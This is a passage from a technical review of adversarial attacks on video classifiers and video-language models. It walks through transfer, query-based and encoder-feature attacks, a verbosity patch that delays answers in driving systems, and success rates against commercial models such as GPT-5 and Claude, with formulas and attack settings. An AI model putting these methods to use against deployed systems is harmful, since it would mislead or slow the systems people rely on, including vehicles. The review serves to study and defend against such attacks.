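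The gradient-sign step makes the mismatch worse because it changes every frame by the same amount, even where the gradient is tiny. Suppose the surrogate's gradients at one pixel are 0.1, −0.2, 4, −0.2 and 0.1 over five frames. Nearly all the effect on the surrogate comes from the third frame, but the step also lowers the pixel's value in the second and fourth. If the target relies on the fourth frame and has a positive gradient there, the attack pushes the pixel that matters most in the wrong direction.

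### Averaging gradients over shifted clips

Temporal translation, the remedy that Wei and colleagues propose, computes each step from several shifted copies of the clip. The attacker shifts the clip by up to K frames in either direction, with frames that leave one end returning at the other. They compute a gradient for each copy, shift the gradients back into line and average them:

g = Σ_i ω_i · S_(−i)( ∇L( S_i(x + δ), y ) ), for i from −K to K

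Here S_i shifts a clip by i frames. The weights ω_i add up to one and are largest for small shifts. They used K = 7, so each step takes 15 gradients instead of one.

If the gradient in the example stays the same as the clip shifts, averaging over shifts of −1, 0 and 1 with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ turns the five gradients into 0.025, 0.925, 1.9, 0.925 and 0.025. All are now positive, so the step pushes the fourth frame the right way. In a linear model the gradient never changes, so temporal translation only blurs it across frames. This blurring may partly explain why the method works, since Xie and colleagues also found that smoothly varying noise transfers well.

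Wei and colleagues made their examples on the three 101-layer networks, with a budget of 16 brightness levels, and tested them on the others. Temporal translation raised the success rate of the plain ten-step attack by more than 30 percentage points on every target when the surrogate was the non-local network or SlowFast. It helped little when the surrogate was TPN, which they attribute to TPN being less sensitive to temporal patterns. The average success rate was 61.56% on Kinetics-400 and 48.60% on UCF101.

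The method also improved attacks that already had other aids to transfer. The table gives average success rates over all three surrogates.

| Attack | UCF101, alone | UCF101, with translation | Kinetics-400, alone | Kinetics-400, with translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, averaged over small shifts of the picture | 46.0% | 52.5% | 54.4% | 63.2% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 33.6% | 44.8% | 40.6% | 63.5% |

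Ten-step examples transferred much worse than one-step examples, as in some tests on photographs. Adding momentum alone did not close the gap. Adding both momentum and temporal translation closed it on Kinetics-400 but not on UCF101.

A mismatch in timing cannot be the whole explanation. If shifts helped only by stopping the perturbation from depending on particular moments, large shifts should work at least as well as small ones. With the non-local network as the surrogate, however, the ten-step attack succeeded 43.4% of the time with small shifts, 26.8% with shifts of around half the clip, and 23.3% with frames moved to random positions. Wei and colleagues say that small shifts produce more stable gradients. Another possible reason is that averaging over neighbouring frames smooths the perturbation, while averaging over distant ones mixes gradients from unrelated moments.

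### Fooling a video network with an image network

The same four researchers then did without a video surrogate altogether. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, attacked each frame separately, using networks trained only on ImageNet photographs. An image network has no label for "catching a baseball", so the attack does not try to change a label. It disrupts the network's internal features instead:

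minimise cos( h(x_t + δ_t), h(x_t) ) subject to max |δ_t| ≤ ε

Here x_t is frame t, δ_t is its perturbation, and h gives the features from a middle layer of the image network. The cosine is 1 when the old and new features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The search starts from a change of a hundredth of a brightness level, because with no change the cosine is at its maximum, where its gradient is zero. After 60 steps the attacker puts the altered frames back in order.

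The idea relies on image and video networks having similar features. Wei and colleagues found that features from the first block of the video networks resembled those from suitable layers of the image networks "to a certain extent", on both clean and adversarial frames. They report training the video networks from scratch on Kinetics-400, so the resemblance should not come from shared ImageNet weights.

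The method fooled the same six video networks on an average of 77.88% of Kinetics-400 videos and 65.68% of UCF101 videos when it attacked four image networks at once with a budget of 16 levels. Both averages are about 17 points higher than those for temporal translation, which needs a video network, but the comparison is rough because the averages cover different pairings of surrogates and targets. Among single image networks, ResNet-101 did best, with 75.0% on Kinetics-400, while AlexNet, SqueezeNet and VGG-16 reached 54% to 58%. Wei and colleagues suggest that ResNet-101's features are the most similar to those of the six video networks because all six are built on three-dimensional ResNets.

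Attacks that treat a video as a set of separate images ignore the links between frames. *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos* (Wang, Guo and Wang, 2023) uses these links in two ways. The global part blends pairs of frames and looks for perturbations that also disrupt the features of the blended images, so that the gradient for one frame includes information from others. The local part makes the features of neighbouring perturbed frames less alike by adding their average cosine similarity, with a weight of 0.01, to the loss being minimised.

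The next table compares this method with the paper's own rerun of the frame-by-frame attack. The budget is again 16 levels, and each figure is an average over the six video networks.

| Image network | UCF101, frame by frame | UCF101, global-local | Kinetics-400, frame by frame | Kinetics-400, global-local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39.4% | 45.9% | 57.8% | 62.3% |
| SqueezeNet | 36.3% | 44.6% | 55.4% | 62.3% |
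| VGG-16 | 36.6% | 46.7% | 56.4% | 69.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 61.2% | 68.8% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| All four together | 68.2% | 72.6% | 78.8% | 82.3% |

Wang and colleagues also tried another image network, DenseNet-121, as a surrogate. On Kinetics-400 it reached 81.7% with the frame-by-frame attack and 84.0% with theirs. The best attack they ran on a video surrogate, TPN-101, reached 82.6%, and only after an extra stage of fine-tuning. DenseNet-121 outperformed ResNet-101 even though it is not a ResNet, so a shared architecture explains at most part of why some image networks are better surrogates.

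### What this implies about motion

These attacks show that video networks depend heavily on features that an image network also computes. The frame-by-frame attack uses no information about movement and still fools the targets on most videos. Wang and colleagues tested their two additions separately. On Kinetics-400, the local part, which targets change over time, changed the success rate by between −0.6 and +2.4 points, while blending frames raised it by between 1.5 and 9.6 points. The local part helped more on UCF101 with one image network, ResNet-101, adding 6.1 points.

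The networks may still use motion. To recognise a throw, a network has to find the arm in each frame before it can track the arm's movement, so a perturbation that hides the arm would defeat the network whether it relies on motion or appearance. The attack also computes a separate pattern for each frame, so the noise may change between frames and disturb the apparent movement.

On Kinetics-400, Wei and colleagues' attack did worse than the best attacks that used TPN-101 as a surrogate. They suggest that this dataset contains richer motion than UCF101, and that image networks cannot capture it. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their attack succeeding more often on Kinetics-400 than on UCF101. The video networks were less accurate on Kinetics-400, so their correct answers there may have been easier to change.

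Both datasets are poorly suited to studying the role of motion, because networks can recognise many of their actions from appearance alone. Neither image-to-video study included a dataset like Something-Something-V2, where the order of events matters more. If the attack were much less effective there, that would be good evidence that its success on Kinetics-400 depends on the dataset as much as on the networks.

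### V-BAD: correcting an image network's guess

An attacker who can query the target can improve on the perturbation a surrogate provides. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, introduced V-BAD, which takes an initial perturbation from image networks and corrects it using the target's outputs. It needs only the target's top label and its probability.

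Estimating the gradient one pixel value at a time would be hopeless, since a clip of 32 frames at 224 by 224 pixels has 4.8 million values. V-BAD repeats a cheaper cycle:

1. Pass each frame through three ImageNet networks and find the direction of change, +1 or −1 for each pixel value, that moves their internal features towards those of random noise. This is the tentative perturbation.
2. Divide each frame into an 8-by-8 grid of patches. A 32-frame clip then has 2,048 patches.
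3. Give every patch a random weight, add the weighted pattern to the clip and query the target. Then subtract the same pattern and query again. Repeat this with 24 sets of random weights, for 48 queries in all.
4. Estimate from the answers how much each patch's pattern helps the attack.
5. Take a small signed step in the corrected direction, keep the clip within the budget, and start again.

The estimate in the fourth step comes from a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). Let u_m be the tentative pattern in patch m, scaled to unit length, and d_(k,m) the random weight of that patch in trial k. Leaving out a transformation of the losses by rank, the estimated weight is

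v_m = (1/48σ) Σ_k d_(k,m) · [ L(x + σ Σ_j d_(k,j) u_j) − L(x − σ Σ_j d_(k,j) u_j) ]

where σ sets the size of the trial changes and L is the loss the attacker wants to raise. If the loss tends to be higher whenever patch m has a positive weight, v_m comes out positive. The other patches also affect each answer, but their weights are random, so their influence tends to cancel over many trials.

The signed step then discards the size of v_m and keeps only its sign. Every pixel value in the patch changes by the same amount, either following the tentative pattern if the sign is one way or reversing it if the sign is the other, so the 48 queries determine only this one choice for each patch.

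For a targeted attack, V-BAD starts from a video of the desired class and moves it step by step towards the original, while checking that the classifier still assigns the desired class. The table gives the average number of queries for successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets. The perturbation budget is 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels, and the limit is 300,000 queries.

| Target and goal | UCF101 | HMDB51 | Kinetics-400 |
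|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, any wrong label | 3,642 (100%) | 1,152 (100%) | 1,012 (100%) |
| CNN with LSTM, any wrong label | 784 (100%) | 197 (100%) | 293 (100%) |
| I3D, chosen label | 60,687 (98.0%) | 34,260 (96.8%) | 54,528 (100%) |
| CNN with LSTM, chosen label | 84,294 (93.1%) | 44,944 (98.0%) | 70,897 (97.0%) |

At 48 queries a step, 197 queries amount to about four steps. A version that estimates a weight for every pixel and uses no image network needed 11,571 queries to make I3D give UCF101 videos any wrong label, about three times as many as V-BAD. On the CNN with an LSTM, it needed 12,628, or sixteen times as many. The CNN with an LSTM extracts its features with an ImageNet network, so the image networks' estimates probably work better on it.

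Jiang and colleagues also tested the parts of V-BAD on videos from 20 UCF101 classes. With random tentative patterns, the attack took 107,499 queries on average and succeeded 95% of the time. With patterns from the three image networks, it took 49,797 queries on average and always succeeded. Scattering each patch's pixels at random over the clip raised the average to 77,881, presumably because this breaks up the local structure in the patterns.

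V-BAD's gradient estimates were very poor. For UCF101 videos, the cosine between its corrected direction and the true gradient averaged only 0.0047. That is about ten times the typical size for a random direction in 4.8 million dimensions (about 0.0005, positive or negative), but still almost at right angles to the gradient. The image networks' tentative patterns had an average cosine of −0.0003, so they pointed very slightly the wrong way. The correction still works because it can reverse any patch. Over dozens of steps, the useful part of each estimate presumably adds up while the errors partly cancel.

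### Saving queries by choosing frames

Another way to shrink the search is to change only a small part of the video. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) builds on Opt-attack, a method for images. Opt-attack takes the direction from the original to an input that the target model assigns to another class, measures how far along that direction the label changes, and then looks for directions in which it changes at a shorter distance.

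The heuristic attack first removes unnecessary frames from this starting direction. It takes out one frame at a time, queries the target, and ranks the frames by how confident the target remains in the wrong label. It then drops frames, starting with those whose removal leaves the target most confident, as long as the label stays wrong and the average perturbation stays below a limit. It also restricts the changes to the parts of each frame that a saliency detector picks out, usually the foreground.

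The next table gives the median number of queries for an untargeted attack on 16-frame clips. LRCN is the recurrent network of Donahue and colleagues.

| Dataset and target | All frames | Chosen frames | Chosen frames and regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, C3D | 17,998 | 16,292 | 12,940 |
| UCF101, LRCN | 12,360 | 14,714 | 8,422 |
| HMDB51, C3D | 14,510 | 13,537 | 10,616 |
| HMDB51, LRCN | 18,655 | 15,370 | 13,312 |

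Choosing frames reduced the number of queries by 7% to 18% in three cases and increased it by 19% in the fourth. Most of the overall reduction came from choosing regions. Finding the right frames takes about 12% of the queries in untargeted attacks and 40% in targeted ones. In targeted attacks on C3D with UCF101, choosing frames alone raised the median number of queries from 207,945 to 313,229.

Yan, Wei and Li (2020), in *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the heuristic attack picks its frames before the main attack begins and never changes them. They trained a small recurrent network, the agent, to select frames. They rewarded it for choosing frames that differ from one another and represent the video well, and also when the resulting attack needs only a small perturbation. The attack on the selected frames combines a starting guess from an image network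 with NES, much as V-BAD does.

With a limit of 30,000 queries, their untargeted attacks on C3D gave these results:

| Attack | UCF101: queries | UCF101: success | HMDB51: queries | HMDB51: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-attack | 15,076 | 74% | 13,274 | 76% |
| Heuristic | 13,610 | 79% | 11,871 | 78% |
| Agent with feedback from the target | 9,402 | 86% | 24,949 | 98% |
| Agent without feedback | 8,368 | 83% | 10,728 | 94% |

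The agent with feedback needed fewer queries than the heuristic attack on UCF101 but twice as many on HMDB51. The agent in the last row learned from videos beforehand and never received a reward from the target. It used fewer queries than the agent with feedback in all four tests, two of them on LRCN. Its success rate was higher on LRCN and slightly lower on C3D. So feedback, the paper's main idea, does not seem to save queries. The advantage over the heuristic attack may come more from the image network's guess and NES than from better frames.

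Feedback reduced the average perturbation in three of the four tests. However, Yan and colleagues average the perturbation over the whole video, including frames they left unchanged. On 20 videos, choosing frames cut this average from 6.50 levels to 1.86 while leaving about 75% of the frames untouched. The altered frames therefore changed by about 7.3 levels on average, slightly more than without frame selection.

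### Motion and geometry as search directions

Instead of restricting where the perturbation may go, an attacker can try more promising directions. Two later attacks keep a running estimate g of the gradient and refine it with pairs of queries. They draw a random direction π and compare the loss on either side of the current estimate:

g ← g + η · [ L(x + β(g + sπ)) − L(x + β(g − sπ)) ] / (βs) · π

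Here β and s are small numbers that set the size of the trial changes, and η is a learning rate. If leaning towards π raises the loss, g moves towards π, and otherwise it moves away. The attacker then takes a signed step along g. Because g carries over from one step to the next, the attack keeps using earlier answers, whereas V-BAD estimates its weights afresh each time.

The two attacks differ in how they draw π. *Motion-Excited Sampler* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) rearranges random noise according to the movement in the video, taken either from optical flow or from the motion vectors already stored in compressed video files. Pixels in a frame that move in the same way receive the same noise value, so a moving arm gets one value and the still background another. Since the pixels of one object probably need similar changes, such a direction should be more useful than noise drawn independently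 for each pixel.

They compared four attacks on I3D with a budget of 0.03, or about eight brightness levels. The table gives average queries, with success rates in brackets. A failed attack counts as 60,000 queries.

| Attack | Something-Something-V2 | HMDB51 | Kinetics-400 | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES with plain noise | 11,552 (87.0%) | 13,237 (84.3%) | 11,423 (89.3%) | 23,531 (69.2%) |
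| Running estimate, no motion | 968 (100%) | 4,549 (99.8%) | 3,697 (99.0%) | 10,590 (89.1%) |
| V-BAD | 7,239 (97.7%) | 5,064 (100%) | 4,047 (99.8%) | 8,819 (97.0%) |
| Motion-excited sampler | 592 (100%) | 3,915 (100%) | 2,717 (99.0%) | 4,748 (98.0%) |

V-BAD needs far more queries in this comparison than in its own paper, which allowed a larger query budget and left failed attacks out of the average. The motion-excited sampler needs between 23% and 92% fewer queries than V-BAD. The 92% reduction is on Something-Something-V2, where the running estimate without motion needed only 968 queries, so motion accounts for little of that reduction.

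To test whether real movement matters, Zhang and colleagues replaced the motion maps with invented ones that were non-zero in the same places. On videos from 80 Kinetics-400 classes, the attack needed 3,089 queries with the real maps and 8,610 or 10,250 with the invented ones. This is good evidence that the pattern of movement helps the attack, and not just the grouping of pixels.

The choice of loss matters about as much as the use of motion. The sampler uses the gap between the target's two highest raw scores as its loss. On 30 UCF101 classes, replacing this gap with the ordinary loss raised the number of queries from 6,876 to 17,362, compared with 15,798 when motion was removed. V-BAD was designed for a target that reveals only its top label and that label's probability, so the comparison between V-BAD and the sampler may partly reflect the extra information the sampler receives.

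GEO-TRAP, described in *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (Li, Aich and colleagues, 2021), draws random noise for a single frame and shifts, rotates, stretches or skews it to make the noise for every frame, without using the video's own motion. Six random numbers describe each transformation. A 32-frame clip at 224 by 224 pixels needs 150,528 numbers for the single-frame noise and 192 for the transformations, about a thirty-second of what separate noise for every frame would need. The attacker draws new noise and new transformations for each pair of queries.

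In targeted attacks on Jester, a hand-gesture dataset, GEO-TRAP needed about 73.55% fewer queries than the motion-excited sampler and succeeded slightly more often. Li and colleagues also found that its gradient estimates were closer to the true gradient. The size of the search space cannot be the only reason for the reduction in queries, since V-BAD estimates only 2,048 weights for a clip of that length and still needs more queries than the motion-excited sampler. The new attacks also link frames through a pattern that moves or changes shape gradually, whereas V-BAD's image networks produce a separate pattern for every frame.

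## Video foundation models and video-language models

Image networks can serve as surrogates for video classifiers because an attacker can disturb a network's internal features without using its labels. The same approach suits video foundation models, the large pretrained encoders that developers reuse for many tasks. Many of these encoders have public weights, so an attacker can download the encoder that a target model was built on.

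A video-language model usually has three parts. An encoder turns sampled frames into features, and a connector converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then writes an answer based on these vectors and the question. The language model receives the video only through the encoder, so if the features are wrong, it cannot check them against the original frames.

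### Attacking an encoder without knowing the task

Let z = f(x) be the features that the encoder f computes for a clip x, and let L be the loss on the developer's task. By the chain rule, the input gradient has two factors:

∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂z) · (∂z/∂x)

An attacker with the encoder's weights can compute the second factor. The first factor depends on the task and on the layers the developer added, and the attacker may know nothing about either. The attacker therefore replaces L with a measure of how far the features have moved from their clean values. Some of the perturbation may change features the task hardly uses, but the attack needs no labels, training data or queries.

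The attacker's second factor is exact if the developer leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only new layers on top, but approximate if the developer also fine-tunes the encoder. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) analysed both cases in *From Pretrain to Pain* and proposed the Transferable Video Attack.

The attack raises the sum of three losses. Let z_t be the clean features of frame t, z′_t the features after the attack, and n the number of frames. The first loss adds up the absolute changes in the features:

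F = Σ_t ‖z′_t − z_t‖₁

The second is a contrastive loss, which measures how well each clean frame can be matched with its own altered version:

C₁ = −(1/n) Σ_i log [ exp(z_i · z′_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i · z′_j / τ) ]

The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from poor ones. Suppose there are four frames and, after division by τ, a clean frame scores 5 with its own altered version and 1 with each of the other three altered frames. The loss for that clean frame is then 0.05. If the attack lowers the 5 to 1, the clean frame matches all four altered frames equally well and the loss rises to 1.39. C₂ is the same loss with the clean and altered frames swapped, and the attack uses the average, C = (C₁ + C₂)/2.

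The attack maximises this loss, which moves clean and altered features apart. Lu and colleagues describe the loss as aligning them, which it does when training minimises it. They average the two directions because, according to their derivation, C₁ only pushes an altered frame away from its own clean version, while C₂ also pulls it towards other frames. But the derivation omits the terms in which the altered frame appears in the denominators for other clean frames. With those terms included, both directions push the frame away from its clean version and pull it towards other frames, and they differ only in the weights. The average still worked better than C₁ alone in their tests.

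The third loss rises as neighbouring altered frames become less alike:

T = (1/(n−1)) Σ_t [ 1 − cos(z′_t, z′_(t+1)) ]

The attack raises F + C + T with the usual iterative gradient-sign steps.

### From features to missed actions

Lu and colleagues first tested the attack on temporal action detection, in which a model finds the actions in a long video and marks when each one starts and ends. Performance is measured by mean average precision, which is higher when a model finds the right actions at the right times with few false alarms. They computed the perturbations on the original VideoMAE encoder in four steps of two brightness levels each, with a limit of eight levels on the total change. The detectors ActionFormer, TriDet and DyFaDet use a frozen encoder, while AdaTAD uses a fine-tuned VideoMAE.

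The table gives the scores on the THUMOS14 dataset. FTM, the best earlier attack tested, mixes perturbations into the surrogate's features to improve transfer. The last row shows the results of combining FTM with the new losses.

| Attack | ActionFormer | TriDet | DyFaDet | AdaTAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.40% | 49.85% | 49.85% | 53.17% |
| Iterative, first loss only | 7.59% | 6.94% | 8.29% | 21.08% |
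| FTM | 3.55% | 3.40% | 4.60% | 14.17% |
| Transferable Video Attack with FTM | 0.79% | 0.40% | 0.45% | 3.05% |

AdaTAD keeps more of its score than the others under every attack, which is consistent with fine-tuning making the attacker's gradient less accurate. But fine-tuning offers little protection. Pushing the features away from their clean values accounts for nearly two-thirds of AdaTAD's total drop, so most of the damage comes from access to the shared encoder rather than from the new losses.

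Of the two added losses, the contrastive one matters far more. Without FTM, the first loss alone leaves an average score of 10.98% across the four detectors. Adding the contrastive loss lowers this to 4.00%, while adding the temporal loss lowers it only to 9.90%. Using all three losses lowers it to 3.32%. The temporal loss therefore contributes little in these results, although Lu and colleagues stress the role of temporal consistency. The contrastive loss may work well here because it makes frames hard to tell apart, and a detector has to tell them apart to find where an action begins.

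### Wrong answers from video-language models

The same attack works on video-language models. Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on LanguageBind, the encoder that Video-LLaVA uses, with the same budget of eight levels but using 20 steps. The attack made 42.10% of Video-LLaVA's correct answers wrong on MVBench, a set of 20 video tasks, compared with 29.52% for the plain iterative attack. The rate was 79.01% for questions about fine-grained actions but 18.00% for questions about the direction of movement. Perhaps the model answers some questions about direction largely from their wording, so disturbing the video has little effect.

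The method's advantage over simpler attacks nearly disappears with another encoder. In attacks on LLaVA-NeXT through the image encoder SigLIP, the method changed 52.75% of the correct answers on MVBench, compared with 51.51% for the iterative attack with momentum.

An attacker who does not know which encoder the target uses can try an image-language model as a surrogate. In *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with BLIP-2, which answers questions about still images. They split each video into short pieces, took the first frame of each piece as a key frame, and perturbed the key frames in 50 steps with a budget of 16 levels. One loss disrupts the encoder's features, averaged over time and over space. A second disrupts the connector's output and moves it away from captions such as "The man is eating". They then copied each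 key frame's perturbation to the rest of its piece.

The next table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong on MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short videos.

| Perturbation made on | Chat-UniVi | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | VideoChat | Video-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaMA | 11.6% | 25.3% | 15.1% | 64.1% (white-box) |
| CLIP, an image encoder | 32.2% | 33.4% | 41.1% | 36.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 48.4% | 45.5% | 63.1% | 74.9% |

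BLIP-2 works better as a surrogate than a video-language model does, and on Video-LLaMA it even beats the white-box attack. One likely reason is that Video-LLaMA and VideoChat, the two models the attack fools most often, both reuse parts of BLIP-2. The attack also uses information that Lu and colleagues' attack did not, since it builds its captions from the questions and their correct answers. These captions are not essential, because the attack still averages about 48% without them when LLaVA is the surrogate.

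Success rates of this kind need a baseline, because they count correct answers that become wrong and ignore wrong answers that become right. Huang and colleagues also ran the optical-flow attack FMM-Attack. In one test on Video-LLaMA, it had a success rate of 20.7%, yet the model's accuracy rose slightly, from 53.8% to 54.1%. A success rate of about 20% can therefore mean that answers changed without accuracy falling. The BLIP-2 attack, by contrast, cut Video-LLaMA's accuracy to 17.1%.

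### Commercial models

Lu and colleagues also tested perturbations made on SigLIP against two commercial models, doubling the budget to 16/255. On action-recognition questions, the success rate was 48.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% on GPT-5 mini. They report no accuracy figures and no test with random noise for these models, so some of the answers may have changed through ordinary variation.

A change of 16 brightness levels, about 6% of the full range, could well appear as grain on a plain wall or a clear sky. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, viewers often spotted such a change in a still picture.

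Newer models have since replaced both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and the evidence on later commercial models comes mainly from still images. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports improvements over earlier transfer attacks on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. The attack had to combine several surrogates and vary the input at each step because direct transfer worked less well on these models than on open ones.

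The highest rates come from VISTA, a targeted attack that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) describe in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* It succeeds only if the model describes a picture the attacker chose instead of the one it receives. The attacker covers small squares of the original picture, asks a model to describe what is left, and notes which squares change the answer most. The attack then concentrates the perturbation on those squares and takes up to 300 steps to move the picture's features in eight open encoders towards those of the chosen picture.

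The table gives success rates on 100 pairs of images. In these tests, the attacker queried the target model directly, about 121 times per image.

| Budget | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | at most 5% |
| 16/255 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

When an open model answered the questions instead, the attack never queried the target and still reached 93%, 81% and 64% at the largest budget. An earlier transfer attack, M-Attack, had reached 96% on GPT-5 but only 9% on Claude, so VISTA's main gain is on Claude, the most resistant model.

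An attack counts as a success if the descriptions of the altered picture and the chosen one have a similarity score of at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the threshold to 0.5 lowers the three rates to 69%, 59% and 31%. The lower threshold is not obviously too lenient, though, since three human judges agreed with it in 93.7% of the cases they checked. The perturbations are also smaller on average than the budget allows. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report an average signal-to-noise ratio of 30.2 decibels for the version that never queries the target, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about eight levels.

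VISTA's targeted attack on GPT-5 with pictures succeeds far more often than the untargeted attack on GPT-5 mini with videos, even though targeted attacks are harder. This doesn't show that video protects a model, because VISTA uses eight surrogates instead of one and many more steps, and the models and questions also differ. A fair comparison would run the same attack on a video and on a single frame from it.

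### Driving videos

In October 2026, Bin Jahlan and colleagues reported testing their two-stage attack on three models, including Dolphins, which its developers had fine-tuned for driving. The budget was 32 levels for the stage that perturbs detected objects and 16 for the stage that targets motion. The table gives success rates on 800 videos from BDD100K, a driving dataset.

| Model | One gradient-sign step | Iterative attack | Objects only | Both stages |
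|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 25.2% | 47.2% | 32.6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.4% | 44.8% | 45% | 84.2% |
| Dolphins | 18.1% | 36.2% | 46.9% | 46.2% |

The second stage greatly improved the attack on the two general models but had no effect on Dolphins. On 85 scenes from another dataset, nuScenes, it improved the attack on all three models, raising the rate from 37.6% to 47.1% on Dolphins and from 64.7% to 96.5% on Qwen2.5-VL.

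Bin Jahlan and colleagues credit these gains to the disruption of motion, but the second stage also adds more noise, which lowers the structural similarity to the original BDD100K frames from 0.93 to 0.82. It also switches the surrogate from an image-language model to LanguageBind, Video-LLaVA's own encoder. To isolate the effect of motion, they would have to run the second stage without its temporal loss.

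Their word-overlap measure also lacks a baseline, such as a test with random noise of the same size. It does detect some real errors. In one printed example, Dolphins described a car that moved forward and then stopped, but after the attack it described a car driving forward.

### Making a model answer at length

An attacker may want to slow a model down rather than make it answer incorrectly. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a longer answer takes more time and electricity. In *VIDDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a single square patch that makes video-language models give needlessly long answers about many different videos. The patch replaces the pixels in one corner of every frame, so a viewer can see it. The attacker needs the target model's weights to train the patch, but afterwards only has to paste it into each video.

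Training lowers three losses. The first is low when the model assigns a high probability to a long, repetitive text, with extra weight on the opening tokens. The second is the total probability that the first token is "Yes", "No" or the marker that ends an answer. The third discourages the model from stopping during the first K tokens:

(1/K) Σ_k −log(1 − p_k)

Here p_k is the probability that the answer ends at step k. The answer's opening matters most because the model bases each new token on those it has already written, so a rambling opening tends to lead to more rambling.

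The next table shows the effect on average answers, with a limit of 512 tokens. BDDX contains driving videos and VideoSimpleQA general ones.

| Model and dataset | Tokens, clean | Tokens, with patch | Seconds, clean | Seconds, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, BDDX | 2.0 | 411.5 | 0.38 | 11.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, BDDX | 2.0 | 394.6 | 0.16 | 15.57 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, BDDX | 28.4 | 333.5 | 1.12 | 9.38 |
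| Video-LLaVA, VideoSimpleQA | 30.7 | 462.6 | 1.05 | 12.67 |

The first row shows the paper's headline result, an answer more than 205 times as long as the clean one. The ratio is so high largely because the clean answer is only two tokens long. On VideoSimpleQA, the patch makes Video-LLaVA produce even more text, but the ratio is only about 15.

The patch works only on videos similar to those it was trained on. A patch trained on the driving videos in BDDX made LLaVA-NeXT-Video write an average of 486.6 tokens for another set of driving videos, but only 63.0 for VideoSimpleQA. Without a patch, the model's answers on VideoSimpleQA averaged 89.4 tokens in the main experiment, so the patch apparently did not lengthen them.

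In a live system, delays can add up. Suppose a car sends a question every two seconds and the model needs 11 seconds to answer each one. The second question waits nine seconds for its turn, so its answer arrives 20 seconds after the car sent it, and the third answer takes 29 seconds. Tang and colleagues simulated such a queue and found delays that would leave a driver too little time to take over. A developer who needs only a yes or no could avoid most of the delay by capping the answer at a few tokens.

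### Do sampling and pooling dilute small perturbations?

Tang and colleagues chose a visible patch because they believe video-language models filter out fainter changes. These models sample only some frames and often pool features over time, which would dilute a perturbation before it reaches the language model.

This is plausible for a perturbation that covers only a few frames, because the clean frames outweigh it in an average. The best evidence comes from Huang and colleagues. When they perturbed only the key frames, 30% of the total, the average success rate was 32.65%. Copying the same perturbations to the remaining frames raised it to 57.98%, so an attack succeeds less often when it misses some of the frames that the target samples. However, averaging does not weaken a perturbation that pushes every frame's features in the same direction.

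The evidence in *VIDDoS* is harder to interpret. With Qwen3-VL on BDDX, the patch produced 172.6 tokens on average, while faint additive noise produced 2.0, the same as a clean video. The paper first describes the noise as covering the full frame but calls it "patch delta" when discussing the result, so the noise may have covered only the patch's area. The noise also has to stay within a budget, while the patch can take any colour. If the noise was the same in every frame, as the patch was, pooling over time cannot explain why only the patch worked.

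Two image attacks that Tang and colleagues adapted to video also had almost no effect. One of them, Verbose Images, gave nearly the same answer lengths as random noise on all three models. Dilution would explain this, but so would a failed adaptation. They also found that the patch produced longer answers when the model sampled 8 frames (371.4 tokens) than when it sampled 16 (172.6), so more frames weakened the attack even though the patch was in all of them. However, the same model and dataset gave 394.6 tokens in the main results, so the numbers vary a good deal between experiments.

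Small perturbations can affect the language model. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes a targeted attack on Qwen3-VL, limited to changes of two brightness levels and tested on 128 pairs of videos at four sampling rates. On the strictest measure, the attack succeeded on 57.8% of pairs at 0.5 frames per second, 55.5% at 1, 63.3% at 2 and 60.9% at 4. The two lowest rates sample the same four frames, so the difference of three pairs between their results gives an idea of the random variation. Going from four frames to twenty did not weaken the attack.

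That attack computes a new perturbation for each video, whereas the noise in *VIDDoS* had to work on many videos and produce a long answer. Either difference could explain why the per-video attack succeeds at two levels and the *VIDDoS* noise fails. The per-video attackers also knew the sampling rate, since they made and tested each perturbation at the same rate. If a perturbation covered only the four frames sampled at the lowest rate and the model then sampled twenty, at least sixteen of them would be clean, and dilution could matter again.

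## Adversarial training and other defences, from images to video

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against its current weights. Researchers first used it to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary images, and later mainly to make them harder to fool.

Szegedy and colleagues tried adversarial training in 2013 on a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced some of them with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training data. The test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with only weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout (switching off random units during training). They did not report whether the network had also become harder to fool.

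"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reports that adversarial training reduced test error only when hidden layers were perturbed as well as images. Perturbed outputs from each layer were kept in a separate pool and used to train the layers above it. Each new example required a full L-BFGS search, which made larger experiments impractical.

### Training on gradient-sign examples

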